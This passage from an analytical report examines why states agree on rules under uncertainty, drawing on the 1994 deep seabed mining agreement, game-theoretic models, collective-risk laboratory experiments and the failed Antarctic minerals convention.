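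| A publicly funded competitor | States had to finance the Enterprise's first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures under the same rules as other miners |

Three votes in a chamber of four can now block a decision, whereas the old three-quarters rule required ten votes in the full Council. The agreement also offers a consumer seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect. That state is the United States, and because the date is fixed, no other country can acquire the seat by outgrowing it. Until mining revenue covers the Authority's expenses, the five largest contributors to its budget sit on the Finance Committee, which decides by consensus.

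The State Department said that the agreement "fully meets" the American objections, which slightly overstated the result on amendments. A member of the Council can block an amendment before states vote on it, but a party without a seat can still be bound against its will. The United States would rely for protection on its Council seat rather than on a right to refuse amendments.

Developing countries kept the common heritage principle, the Authority and the division of each area into two sites, but the agreement weakened their hold on the reserved site. The company that gave up the site has the first right to develop it jointly with the Enterprise. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the site within 15 years, the company can apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

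The drafters also specified more carefully which states had to join. The convention had needed only 60 ratifications, from any states. The 1994 agreement needed 40 states to accept it, including at least seven with pioneer investments, five of them developed countries. States could apply the agreement provisionally before it took full effect, so that the old terms would not govern the Authority when it opened on 16 November 1994. The agreement took full effect on 28 July 1996, according to vLex's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*.

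### Why the other side gave way

The State Department's commentary, printed by the U.S. Senate, starts with a decade of fairly low metal prices. Companies had cut back exploration, and most states no longer saw a need for a large organisation with detailed commercial rules. With no mining in prospect, developing countries gave up little immediate income when they dropped the ceiling and the old charges.

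Economic thinking had also changed. As the Cold War ended, governments in Eastern Europe and many developing countries turned towards markets, and fewer of them wanted an international company with privileges over private ones. The General Assembly acknowledged this in the resolution that adopted the agreement. The resolution's wording supports the State Department's account, although the department had an interest in presenting the outcome as a victory for market principles.

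The deadline probably mattered most. The convention received its sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, so it would take effect a year later. Almost all the ratifications were from developing countries, and no major industrial power had joined. Without a revision, the Authority would have opened without most of the companies able to mine or the governments best able to fund it. The seabed terms might also have kept major maritime powers out of the whole convention, including the parts on shipping and coastal waters that nearly everyone wanted.

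The negotiators responded partly by agreeing only on general principles and leaving detailed mining rules until states knew what commercial mining would look like. Those rules are still unfinished, but a state whose company wants to mine can ask the Council to complete them within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider an application to mine.

### Why the Senate has not consented

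President Clinton sent the convention and the agreement to the Senate on 7 October 1994. Republicans won control of the Senate the next month, and Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on them. The committee approved the convention in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared that they opposed it, just enough to deny it the required two-thirds.

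Opponents also object to provisions outside Part XI, because they do not want an international body to have authority over American companies or receive money from them. Under Article 82, for example, a coastal state must pay a share of the value of the oil and minerals it extracts from its continental shelf beyond 200 miles. The share starts at 1 percent in the sixth year of production and rises to 7 percent by the twelfth. The 1994 agreement did not change these terms. The State Department considered the payments a modest price for secure rights over a wide shelf.

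Opponents also cite Reagan. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary for 29 June 1982, in which he wrote that he would not sign the convention "even without seabed mining provisions". Ten days later he publicly praised most of the rest of it. The entry is too short to reveal his reasons, but it is evidence that better mining terms might not have persuaded him to sign.

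Staying out of the convention has also seemed to do the United States little harm. Since 1983 it has followed the convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters and treated them as customary law. It therefore enjoys much of what it negotiated for without accepting the mining terms, although it has no vote in the Authority. American ships have not lost the right to pass through straits, so senators who oppose the convention do not have to defend such a loss.

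### Redistribution or bad timing

Doug Bandow, a former deputy American representative at the conference, called the terms an "avaricious grab" for the resources, money and technology of industrial nations, in a letter that the Reagan Library keeps with *Statement of Northcutt Ely* (Ely, 1982), a lawyer's testimony to Congress. Good evidence supports Bandow's view that redistribution made the bargain fail. The United States and Britain objected particularly to compulsory technology transfer, and every major industrial country signed the 1994 agreement after negotiators had removed that clause and the duty to fund the Enterprise.

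But the United States had not always rejected redistribution. It voted for the common heritage principle in 1970, offered to help finance the Enterprise in 1976, and in 1980 taxed its own miners for the benefit of other countries. France and Japan, whose companies also hoped to mine, voted for the convention with the terms the United States disliked still in it. Much of Reagan's list concerned control over decisions, amendments and access, which would have mattered even if the Authority had no money to distribute.

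The other explanation is that states negotiated before anyone could estimate what the minerals were worth. Ely had made a version of this argument in the 1960s, when he proposed waiting until there was enough competition and friction to justify a licensing system. Pardo quoted him to disagree, but later events support Ely on the economics. Rabitz attributes much of the early interest to excessive optimism about nodules. The conference wrote a 25-year nickel formula and a scale of charges for an industry that did not exist, and states discarded both in 1994.

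Concern about precedent explains the American refusal better than uncertainty about prices does. Reagan knew that mining was not yet profitable. If it stayed that way, the United States would lose little revenue or technology under Part XI, so it had no urgent financial reason to refuse. But regardless of the price of nickel, an international body with its own company, access to private technology and the power to bind dissenting members could have become a model for other fields.

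Redistribution and the loss of control therefore explain the American refusal in 1982 better than bad timing does. Bad timing is the better explanation for why the terms were so elaborate and why developing countries later lost so little by giving them up. If negotiators had waited until the value of the minerals was clear, they might have set a more sensible production ceiling, but they would still have known which countries owned the ships and which depended on mines on land.

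## Whether uncertain stakes make agreement easier, in theory

The best-known argument for agreeing on rules early depends on states not knowing who will gain from a rule. It is weak when they are unsure mainly about how much there is to gain, as with the seabed.

### The veil of uncertainty

The argument comes from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who were writing about constitutions. They compared single decisions with general rules. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price for milk because he knows it will cost him money. He may still accept a rule that stops the government from interfering with any prices, since he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose overall. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect them. This "veil of uncertainty" gives them a selfish reason to choose terms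 they could accept whichever side they end up on. According to the economics website Econlib, Buchanan's standard example was liability for accidents, because hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or suffer one.

Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) drew on this work to ask why states agree on rules for some shared problems but not for similar ones. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he attributed the veil to anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time. Mixed interests can also make agreement easier, even when all parties know how an agreement would affect them. Young noted that West Germany was both a major source and a major victim of acid rain, and thought this made the problem easier to solve in Europe than in North America.

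In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "veil of ignorance", asking readers to imagine people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own race, sex or wealth. This imagined ignorance is a test of fairness. Brennan and Buchanan wrote about people who know who they are and pursue their own interests, but are actually ignorant about the future. Their veil therefore hides only what people cannot foresee, and a government with better technology or intelligence than its rivals can foresee more.

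Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews apply Rawls's term to this real uncertainty in RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022). They compare lawmaking to a baseball game in which the teams have not decided whether a ball that hits the foul pole is a home run. Once a batter hits the pole, each team wants the answer that helps it. They argue that the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty avoided this problem by writing rules before anyone could apply them. The ban on contaminating other worlds, for example, preceded any evidence of habitable places beyond Earth. In 2017 NASA destroyed its Cassini probe to avoid contaminating a moon of Saturn where the probe had found a warm ocean.

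Ligor and Matthews think states could still agree on how to pay for clearing space debris and how to share the profits of asteroid mining. Countries would refuse to pay in proportion to the debris they had left in the past, but they might accept a charge on future debris, because nobody knows who will produce the most. The argument for asteroid mining is similar. Both examples overstate the uncertainty. The same commentary reports that SpaceX alone had licences for 12,000 more satellites, so the United States had reason to expect a large share of any charge. Most countries also know that they will not be the first to mine an asteroid, so any uncertainty about who will be first is limited to the few that could be.

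### Who wins, how much and at what risk

A simple example shows what the veil does. Suppose two states are racing for a prize worth 100. If they make an agreement, the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Without one, the winner takes everything and each state spends 10 on the race. A state that thinks its chance of winning is *p* can expect:

*with an agreement: 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p*

*without an agreement: 100p − 10*

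If the state is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result, it accepts the agreement when 30 + 40*p* is greater than 100*p* − 10, which is true when *p* is below two thirds. With even chances, each state expects 50 from the agreement and 40 from the race, so both sign. A state with a 90 percent chance expects 66 from the agreement and 80 from the race, so it refuses.

Now suppose each state believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects 58 from the agreement and 60 from the race, so both refuse the agreement. They cannot both be right, since their chances must add up to 100 percent. Together they would receive 100 under the agreement and only 80 after a race, but each expects the other to bear the loss. The outcome is as uncertain as before, but agreement fails because the states are too confident. The veil therefore works only if they recognise their uncertainty.

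Uncertainty about the size of the prize, by contrast, does not change a risk-neutral state's choice. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, so the average is still 100, and the states divide it in the same proportions as before. The favourite with a 90 percent chance of winning would refuse the agreement at either value, because the rule would probably leave it with less.

The expected size of the prize does matter. If the prize were worth 1,000 and the race still cost each state 10, a state would sign only if its chance of winning was below about 52 percent. If the prize were worth 50, the limit would be about 83 percent. States may therefore agree easily on a prize they think is nearly worthless, even when they know who would win it. This is the low-stakes explanation of the Antarctic Treaty, and it does not depend on a veil.

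States may also be unsure how much harm a race could do. Suppose a race has a 10 percent chance of causing damage of 100 to each state, whoever wins. This expected loss lowers the value of racing by another 10, so each state will sign if its chance of winning is below 83 percent, rather than below 67 percent. If the expected damage were more than 20, even a state certain to win would prefer the agreement. The shared danger makes agreement easier, and would do so equally well if the states knew the exact damage in advance. Doubt about the danger can make agreement harder, because a likely winner can persuade itself that the risk is small. Laboratory experiments have tested how people respond to this kind of doubt.

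Only uncertainty about who will win creates the veil of uncertainty. The example leaves out risk aversion, which would also favour agreement. A race leaves a state with either 90 or −10, while the agreement gives it either 70 or 30. A cautious government might accept a lower average from an agreement to avoid the risk of ending up with −10.

### Keeping the agreement once the winner is known

Uncertainty about who will win helps states to sign, but it ends when someone wins. The winner in the example must then hand over 30 that it could keep by breaking its promise. The rule may therefore need enforcement, even if it was in every state's interest when they agreed to it.

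Some rules avoid this problem. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, modelled cases such as disease control, in which countries contribute to something that benefits them all. In one version, two identical countries can each contribute at a cost of 2. If only one does, both receive a benefit of 3, leaving the contributor with 1 and the other with 3. If both contribute, each is left with 2, and if neither does, each gets nothing. Each country would therefore prefer that only the other contribute. If each decides independently and contributes half the time, there is a one in four chance that neither contributes, and each gets 1.5 on average.

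A rule that chooses the contributor by lot would raise the average to 2. Neither country knows in advance which of them will have to contribute, so both can accept the rule. The one chosen will also comply, because it gets 1 by contributing and nothing by refusing. Arce and Sandler see such coordinated strategies as a way to formalize the veil. But their result depends on the countries being alike. They note that countries that differ would need Rawls's imaginary veil to regard themselves as equals, and that without it, disputes over distribution could keep a vote cycling without a settled result.

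### Power and the length of the deal

Other theorists doubt that states are often so uncertain. Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that states have more trouble choosing between possible agreements than preventing one another from cheating. For instance, two states may both prefer a common standard to none, while each wants its own adopted. Krasner thought that power usually decides which agreement states choose. If he is right, early rules will favour whoever is strong when states write them, and a fair text suggests that power was roughly even or that the strong states did not care.

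Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replied that nearly every agreement involves both problems, because states first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a favourite and holds out for it, losing the benefits of cooperation until one gives way. Once they agree, each can gain briefly by cheating before the other notices and retaliates. States that value the future highly are less tempted to cheat, which is the standard reason to expect more cooperation from them. Fearon showed that they also have more to gain by holding out for better terms.

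If both deals are enforceable and neither state gives way at once, the expected delay in his model is:

*delay = difference between the deals ÷ [discount rate × (1 + both states' costs of waiting − difference between the deals)]*

The discount rate measures how much less a state values benefits next year than benefits now. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, and one deal divides it 0.7 to 0.3 while the other does the reverse. Each state then gets 0.4 a year more from the deal it prefers. If each state loses 0.2 a year by waiting, the expected delay in years is 0.4 divided by the discount rate, which is four years at a rate of 10 percent and twenty years at 2 percent.

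This seems to contradict Brennan and Buchanan, who thought that permanent rules were easier to agree on because nobody could predict their effects. But Fearon assumes that states know which deal they each prefer, so making a deal last longer only gives them more reason to hold out for the one they want. If states cannot tell which terms favour them, they have no reason to hold out. Making a rule last longer therefore makes agreement easier only if the rule's effects become harder to predict faster than they become more important.

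Fearon also considered states that do not know how much their opponents lose by waiting. A state that loses little can hold out longer. In his example, each state knows only its own loss, which is between 1 and 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that loses 2 a year gives way immediately, one that loses 1.5 is prepared to hold out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 for about seventeen. This uncertainty delays agreement because states hold out to show that they lose little by waiting.

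His model suggests another reason why some early agreements come quickly. If states do not expect anyone to enforce a deal, they have little reason to bargain hard over it. A quick agreement may therefore be a sign that the treaty requires little of its parties.

### The value of waiting

States can also postpone a decision until they know more. Whether this helps depends on what they learn. For example, two states might consider a pact to clean up a shared sea, which would cost each of them 40. They know that one will gain 80 from cleaner water and the other 20, but not which. Before they find out, each expects a gain of 50 and a profit of 10, so both sign. If they learn before signing which state will gain only 20, that state refuses and the pact fails. The state that gains more could rescue the pact by paying the other 30, which would leave each with a profit of 10, but governments often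 find such payments hard to arrange.

Now suppose that both states will gain the same amount, either 20 or 90, with equal probability. If they sign at once, each expects a gain of 55 and a profit of 15. If they wait, they sign only if the gain turns out to be 90. Each makes 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 25. Waiting is worth 10 to each, minus any damage in the meantime.

In practice, states usually cannot choose which of these things to learn. A survey that shows how rich a mineral deposit is may also show which company has the best equipment to mine it. Waiting for better estimates therefore risks losing the uncertainty about who will gain, while acting early risks writing bad numbers into a treaty. States could settle the principles early and leave the numbers for later, as they did for the seabed in 1994, but this works only if they cannot already tell from the principles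 who will pay.

### Flexible terms

Rational design theory assumes that states deliberately shape international institutions to solve particular problems. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, compared eight studies of institutions with a list of predictions about membership, scope, central bodies, control and flexibility. One prediction was that states will choose more flexible terms when they are less sure what an agreement will lead to. They may add an escape clause for emergencies, a date for renegotiation or a right to leave. All five studies that examined this prediction supported it. Another prediction was that states will want more power to block decisions when they are uncertain, and both studies that examined it supported it.

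The theory distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about what other states want or are doing. Flexible terms help states deal with unexpected costs but don't show whether a rival is cheating. The theory predicts that states will use a central body that collects information, such as an inspectorate, to detect cheating.

However, flexibility can remove the benefit of the veil. In the example of the shared sea, a right to cancel would let both states sign at once and leave if the pact proved worthless, with each gaining only 20. But if one state gained 80 and the other 20, the second would use the same right to leave, and the pact would collapse. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge a related point from two of their contributors, that states prefer rigid rules when each side's benefits depend on the other carrying out its part exactly.

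The evidence for the theory also has limits. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, a study of the climate regime, observed that researchers had relied heavily on finished institutions to test it. A flexible clause in a treaty may reflect the drafters' uncertainty, but they may have included it for another reason. Koremenos and colleagues also concede that they treat uncertainty as a known risk, with a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, which diplomats in 1967 did not have for the future of space.

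### What the theories predict for the four regimes

The table applies each theory to what governments knew when they negotiated.

| Theory | Antarctica | Outer space | Seabed | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil of uncertainty | Hard to agree on ownership, easier on future uses | Easy for the two rivals to give up claims to the Moon | Hard, because likely miners and losers were known | Hard, because suppliers and recipients were known |
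| Power | Terms suit the states most active there | Terms suit the two space powers | Terms suit the states with mining companies | Terms suit the suppliers |
| Bargaining over lasting deals | Long dispute over permanent terms | Shorter dispute, because parties can leave on a year's notice | Long dispute, because the rival terms were far apart | Long dispute over lasting seats on the Board |
| Value of waiting | Leave minerals for later | Leave mining for later | Leave charges and production limits for later | Start with few powers and add more |
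| Rational design | Vetoes and a later review | Flexible terms | Flexible terms and protection against being outvoted | Inspectors, and rules that states can change |

Uncertainty about the stakes explains the difference between the Moon and the seabed well. It explains atomic energy less well, because 82 states approved the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute even though they knew who would supply the uranium and who would need it. Each side had something to offer the other, so they could trade without that uncertainty. In Antarctica, territorial claims were already decades old, and the treaty's drafters succeeded by leaving ownership undecided.

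The importance of power is clearest in the rules that exempted the nuclear powers from inspection and left spy satellites free to operate. But the theory does not explain why 130 states voted in 1982 for seabed terms that the United States opposed, unless those states expected to change the terms later or to do without American companies. Argentina's success in getting the nuclear ban in Antarctica also fits the theory poorly, because a weak country prevailed when the treaty needed its signature.

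The superpowers and their partners turned rival drafts into the Outer Space Treaty in under six months, while the seabed conference took nine years. The difference seems to support Fearon, but it may have little to do with how long the terms would last. The seabed conference had far more participants and covered far more subjects, and the General Assembly had adopted most of the space rules before 1966.

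The evidence for the prediction of flexible terms is mixed. Koremenos and colleagues themselves describe the Outer Space Treaty as an institution built on "rigid promises", although its drafters knew little about the future of space. But the treaty lets states withdraw on one year's notice and leaves terms undefined, which gives them some of the freedom that the theory predicts. The Antarctic Treaty fits better because it gave every consultative party a veto and the right to call a review conference after thirty years. In 1994, negotiators on the seabed regime dropped the review conference, which could have bound dissenting states, and made decisions easier to block. The United States evidently wanted room to change the rules only if it could also stop other states from changing them.

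## Laboratory experiments on agreement under uncertainty

Governments negotiating a treaty are usually unsure about several things at once, so it is hard to tell from diplomatic history which kinds of uncertainty help or hinder agreement. In a laboratory, researchers can give people real money and vary one unknown at a time.

### The collective-risk game

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, devised the game that many later researchers adapted. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The researchers told some groups that the risk was 90 percent, others 50 percent and others 10 percent.

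A player who gave a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent. Cooperation therefore had a clear advantage only at the 90 percent risk. Five of ten groups reached the target at that level, one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

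Half the groups narrowly missed the target even when the danger was almost certain and everyone knew exactly how to avoid it. Players can save money by giving less if they expect others to cover the gap, and they have no reason to give more if they expect the group to fail. Their main problem is convincing one another that enough of them will pay.

### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

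Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment found that groups cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss from crossing a threshold would be, as long as they knew where the threshold was. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how uncertain the threshold could be before cooperation broke down.

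The experiments used groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap poker chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. Each group played once for money, after five practice rounds.

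Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, within which every value was equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed. To reach any of these thresholds, a group had to use expensive chips, which cost the contributor €0.95 each after a €0.05 refund. If the range was ten chips wide, each additional chip within it reduced the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which was worth €1.50 to the contributor. If the range was twenty chips wide, the chip was worth only €0.75 to the contributor, less than it cost. The group as a whole still benefited, because all ten members gained €0.75.

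A selfish player therefore has reason to help a group reach the top of the range only up to a certain width:

*widest range = loss ÷ (cost of a chip − refund) = 15 ÷ 0.95 = 15.8 chips*

The results changed sharply at about that point.

| Threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | Eight of ten | 98% |
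| 145–155 | 153.5 | Four of ten for certain; the other six had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Greater uncertainty did not make the players less ambitious. With the widest range, they proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged 15.8 each, more than in any other version, but then contributed 7.7 each. In a questionnaire, players facing the wider ranges said they had made proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

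The figures for 150 and for 100–200 came from the 2012 experiment, so they do not confirm it independently. The results also do not set a universal limit on uncertainty, because the limit depends on the stakes. By the same formula, a loss of €30 would have raised the limit to almost 32 chips, giving the groups with ranges of 140–160 and 135–165 a good reason to cooperate.

### Replications and recent work

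Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the same idea over ten rounds with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each player in a group of six received $40 and lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group failed to reach the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round six, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

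Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for those that stayed uncertain throughout. The chance was 38 percent with the less precise warning and 61 percent with the more precise one, but with only ten groups in each version, this improvement could have been random. The more precise warning did clearly increase contributions in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this required just $22 from each player.

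Hurlstone and colleagues regard these results as confirming the earlier ones, but their own calculations suggest that cooperation survived better than the drop from 90 to 42 percent implies. With a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240, players could guarantee success only by contributing everything they had. The group's best plan was to contribute about $107 and accept a 44 percent chance of success. Groups contributed $101 on average, whereas selfish players would have contributed about $11. Players could see over ten rounds whether the others were contributing, which may have sustained their trust. Cooperation failed more clearly in the groups with the less precise warning, which contributed $109 when their best plan was to contribute $156.

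The researchers describe the most precise ranges in both studies as uncertainty of 10 percent, but the ranges are not equivalent. The range of $108–132 extends 10 percent either side of its midpoint, while the range of 145–155 chips extends about 3 percent. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had already failed when the range extended 7 percent either side.

In all these games, the players knew that every threshold within the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, also tested groups that did not know the odds, and found that they cooperated even less. Governments are often in that position, since nobody can give them reliable odds for a climate tipping point or a dangerous level of AI capability.

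The newest studies are mathematical models with no human players. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), the simulated players can pay to learn the threshold before they act. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), some players pay to estimate the risk and cooperate only if it is high enough. These models can suggest new experiments, but they are not evidence of how people behave.

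### Rich and poor players

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added a history of unequal contributions to the game. They kept the €120 target and set the risk at 50 percent. A computer made everyone's decisions for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, three players contributed €4 a round and the other three nothing, so the first three had €28 left and the others had €40. All six then chose their own contributions for seven rounds.

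Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. When players could announce what they intended to give, seven equal groups and six unequal ones reached it. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between five and two could easily be chance. The behaviour within the groups is stronger evidence. In successful groups, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in their first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players gave less.

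The players also disagreed about what was fair. Ninety percent of the poor players thought the rich should contribute more in the free rounds, but only 62 percent of the rich agreed. The computer had assigned these positions at random minutes earlier, yet they already influenced the players' opinions. In other versions of the game, including those in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the cost.

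Communication may help mainly by reassuring people who already want to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups but had no effect on determined free riders.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's position

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested Rawls's veil of ignorance by asking groups to choose a principle for distributing income before members knew what they would receive. Rawls had predicted that people in this situation would agree unanimously to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

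The groups were able to agree, but they generally preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In 1995 Rawls accepted that a principle of this kind was reasonable, though he still preferred his own, according to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014). People behind a veil can also accept more inequality than this. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which they preferred a distribution that favoured whoever ended up at the top. Once they knew their positions, those at the top were content and those at the bottom wanted more equality, and their views changed again when their positions did.

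Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021), in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, examined whether people keep an agreement made behind a veil of ignorance, using a game in which players take turns deciding how much to leave for those after them. Players who did not yet know their place in the order readily agreed on a sustainable plan. But compliance was voluntary, and even a small gain from breaking the plan could undermine it.

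### Agreeing and complying

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict because they measure different stages of cooperation. People agree on a rule more easily when they are uncertain about their own position, but uncertainty about where danger begins undermines their efforts to avoid it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players facing an uncertain threshold still proposed high targets and promised large contributions, but cooperation failed when they had to pay. The agreement in Klaser and colleagues' game was vulnerable at the same stage.

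Players who know the threshold have a selfish reason to comply, because one missing contribution could cause the loss. The veil doesn't create this incentive, so an agreement made behind it may still need enforcement, as the theory suggests.

This problem is less serious for some early treaties than for others. The ban on claiming the Moon does not require states to reach a combined total, so no state has to guess how much restraint is enough. The threshold experiments apply more directly to harm that builds up from many small acts, such as emissions or debris in orbit.

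### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of the players were students, including those in eleven of the twelve studies of threshold uncertainty that Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed. Hurlstone and colleagues also recruited university staff, aged up to 56, and still found that uncertainty reduced contributions. Officials with years of negotiating experience might behave differently.

The sums were also small. Barrett and Dannenberg gave everyone an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money, so their "catastrophe" only reduced a player's winnings. Their formula shows that a larger loss would make it worthwhile to cooperate under more uncertainty, but a state may also have much more to gain by refusing to cooperate.

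Most of the laboratory games ended within one session. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes an experiment in which groups that contributed enough to reach a target earned a bonus of €45 per player. When the researchers instead put the bonus into planting trees, whose benefits would come decades later, every group missed the target. Experiments that pay people the same day therefore probably overestimate how willing states are to act against dangers far in the future.

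Players normally decided for themselves, without voters or a parliament. To make the game more realistic, Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, each with a representative. The most successful representatives gave somewhat less than their share and pushed the others to give more. Domestic politics could therefore reward leaders for bargaining hard even when everyone wants to avoid the danger.

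The lack of any power to punish probably matters most for states, because a treaty can change the consequences of breaking a promise. With a threshold of 140–160 chips, an expensive chip cost its contributor €0.95 and was worth €0.75. A fine of just over €0.20 for each missing chip would have made it worthwhile to complete the group's contribution, if the other players did the same. With a range of 100–200, the fine would have needed to exceed €0.80. The inability to leave matters less, since a player could contribute nothing and still benefit from what the others gave.

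Barrett and Dannenberg also conclude that countries need to enforce cooperation themselves when they do not know where the threshold is. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone layer agreement, which restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. But states must first agree to impose such a penalty, and those that impose it may lose trade as well.

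## Comparisons of treaties that succeeded with treaties that failed

The closest diplomatic history comes to a controlled experiment is two attempts at agreement on the same subject. States agreed on rules for Antarctica in 1959 but not for its minerals in 1988, and for outer space in 1967 but not for the Moon's resources in 1979. They failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946 but accepted a much weaker agency in 1957. No major industrial power ratified the seabed terms of 1982, but most accepted the revision of 1994.

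A treaty counts as a success only if it took effect and bound most of the states able to carry out the activity it regulates. The 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining succeeded only partly by this test, because the United States has not joined.

### The Antarctic minerals convention

The Antarctic Treaty left out minerals, although companies were already interested in them. *Common Heritage or Commonwealth*, Storr's study of Australia's part in negotiations over Antarctica, the seabed and the Moon, draws on Australian archives. It reports that a British Petroleum subsidiary helped pay for an Australian expedition during the International Geophysical Year, and that British Petroleum also funded British and New Zealand expeditions. Exploration that year found no significant deposits.

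Interest in Antarctic minerals revived in the 1970s, especially after the 1973 oil crisis. The claimant states held that their frozen claims included the minerals. Other parties argued that the treaty's freedom of research extended to exploiting what researchers found. In 1977 the parties agreed to a temporary halt on mining, and from 1982 to June 1988 they negotiated rules for it. They meant to act early; a contemporary observer quoted in Rabitz (2023), *Space Resources and the Politics of International Regime Formation*, thought that a commercially significant discovery would make the talks "immeasurably more difficult".

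Countries outside the treaty objected. In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that uninhabited lands belonged to the international community and that the claimants must give them up. In 1986 the Assembly asked the parties to suspend the talks until every country could take part, but they carried on.

The convention would have set up an Antarctic Mineral Resources Commission, with regional committees to issue permits for exploration and development. It also had rules on inspection, environmental protection and liability for damage. Nineteen states signed it. According to Storr, it could not take effect unless all seven claimants joined, so any one of them could block it.

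Australia had entered the talks wanting financial recognition for claimants and a ban on state subsidies that might undercut its own mines. The final text contained neither. Paul Keating, the treasurer, objected that the convention could undermine Australia's claim to the minerals. Other ministers worried about voters on the left, because Greenpeace was campaigning to make Antarctica a "world park" and an election was due by 1990. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Later that year Prime Minister Bob Hawke, who had at first supported the convention, called for a complete ban on mining. France also turned against the convention. Neither country had signed it, and states that had signed then withdrew their support.

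Rabitz attributes the change to concern about environmental damage. Storr thinks Australia acted mainly to protect its exclusive claim and found the environmental case convenient. The Australian cabinet had both motives, and Storr does not prove which one persuaded Hawke. Australian files also contain little evidence of France's motives, though France was a claimant with similar rights to protect.

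A third explanation, that the United Nations "torpedoed" the convention, is weaker because the Assembly's resolution came two years before the parties finished the text, and 19 states signed it anyway. The claim appears in The Strategist's *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024), a commentary from an Australian policy institute.

### The Madrid Protocol

The parties then agreed on a replacement in only about two years. They adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and it took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The protocol also requires states to assess the environmental impact of their activities in Antarctica, and it created a committee to advise on this.

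The ban on Antarctic mining has no expiry date. Until 2048 the consultative parties can change it only by unanimous agreement. After that any of them can call a review conference, but the ban stays in place unless binding rules on mining replace it.

The convention had failed over who could issue permits or tax mines. A ban avoided that question, so states with territorial claims could accept it without weakening those claims. Australia passed its own law against Antarctic mining in 1991, which Storr sees as part of a habit of asserting sovereignty through legislation. Other governments gave up only income they did not expect soon. The protocol did not resolve the old difficulty of distinguishing scientific research from commercial prospecting, because geologists may do much the same work in both.

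### The Moon Agreement

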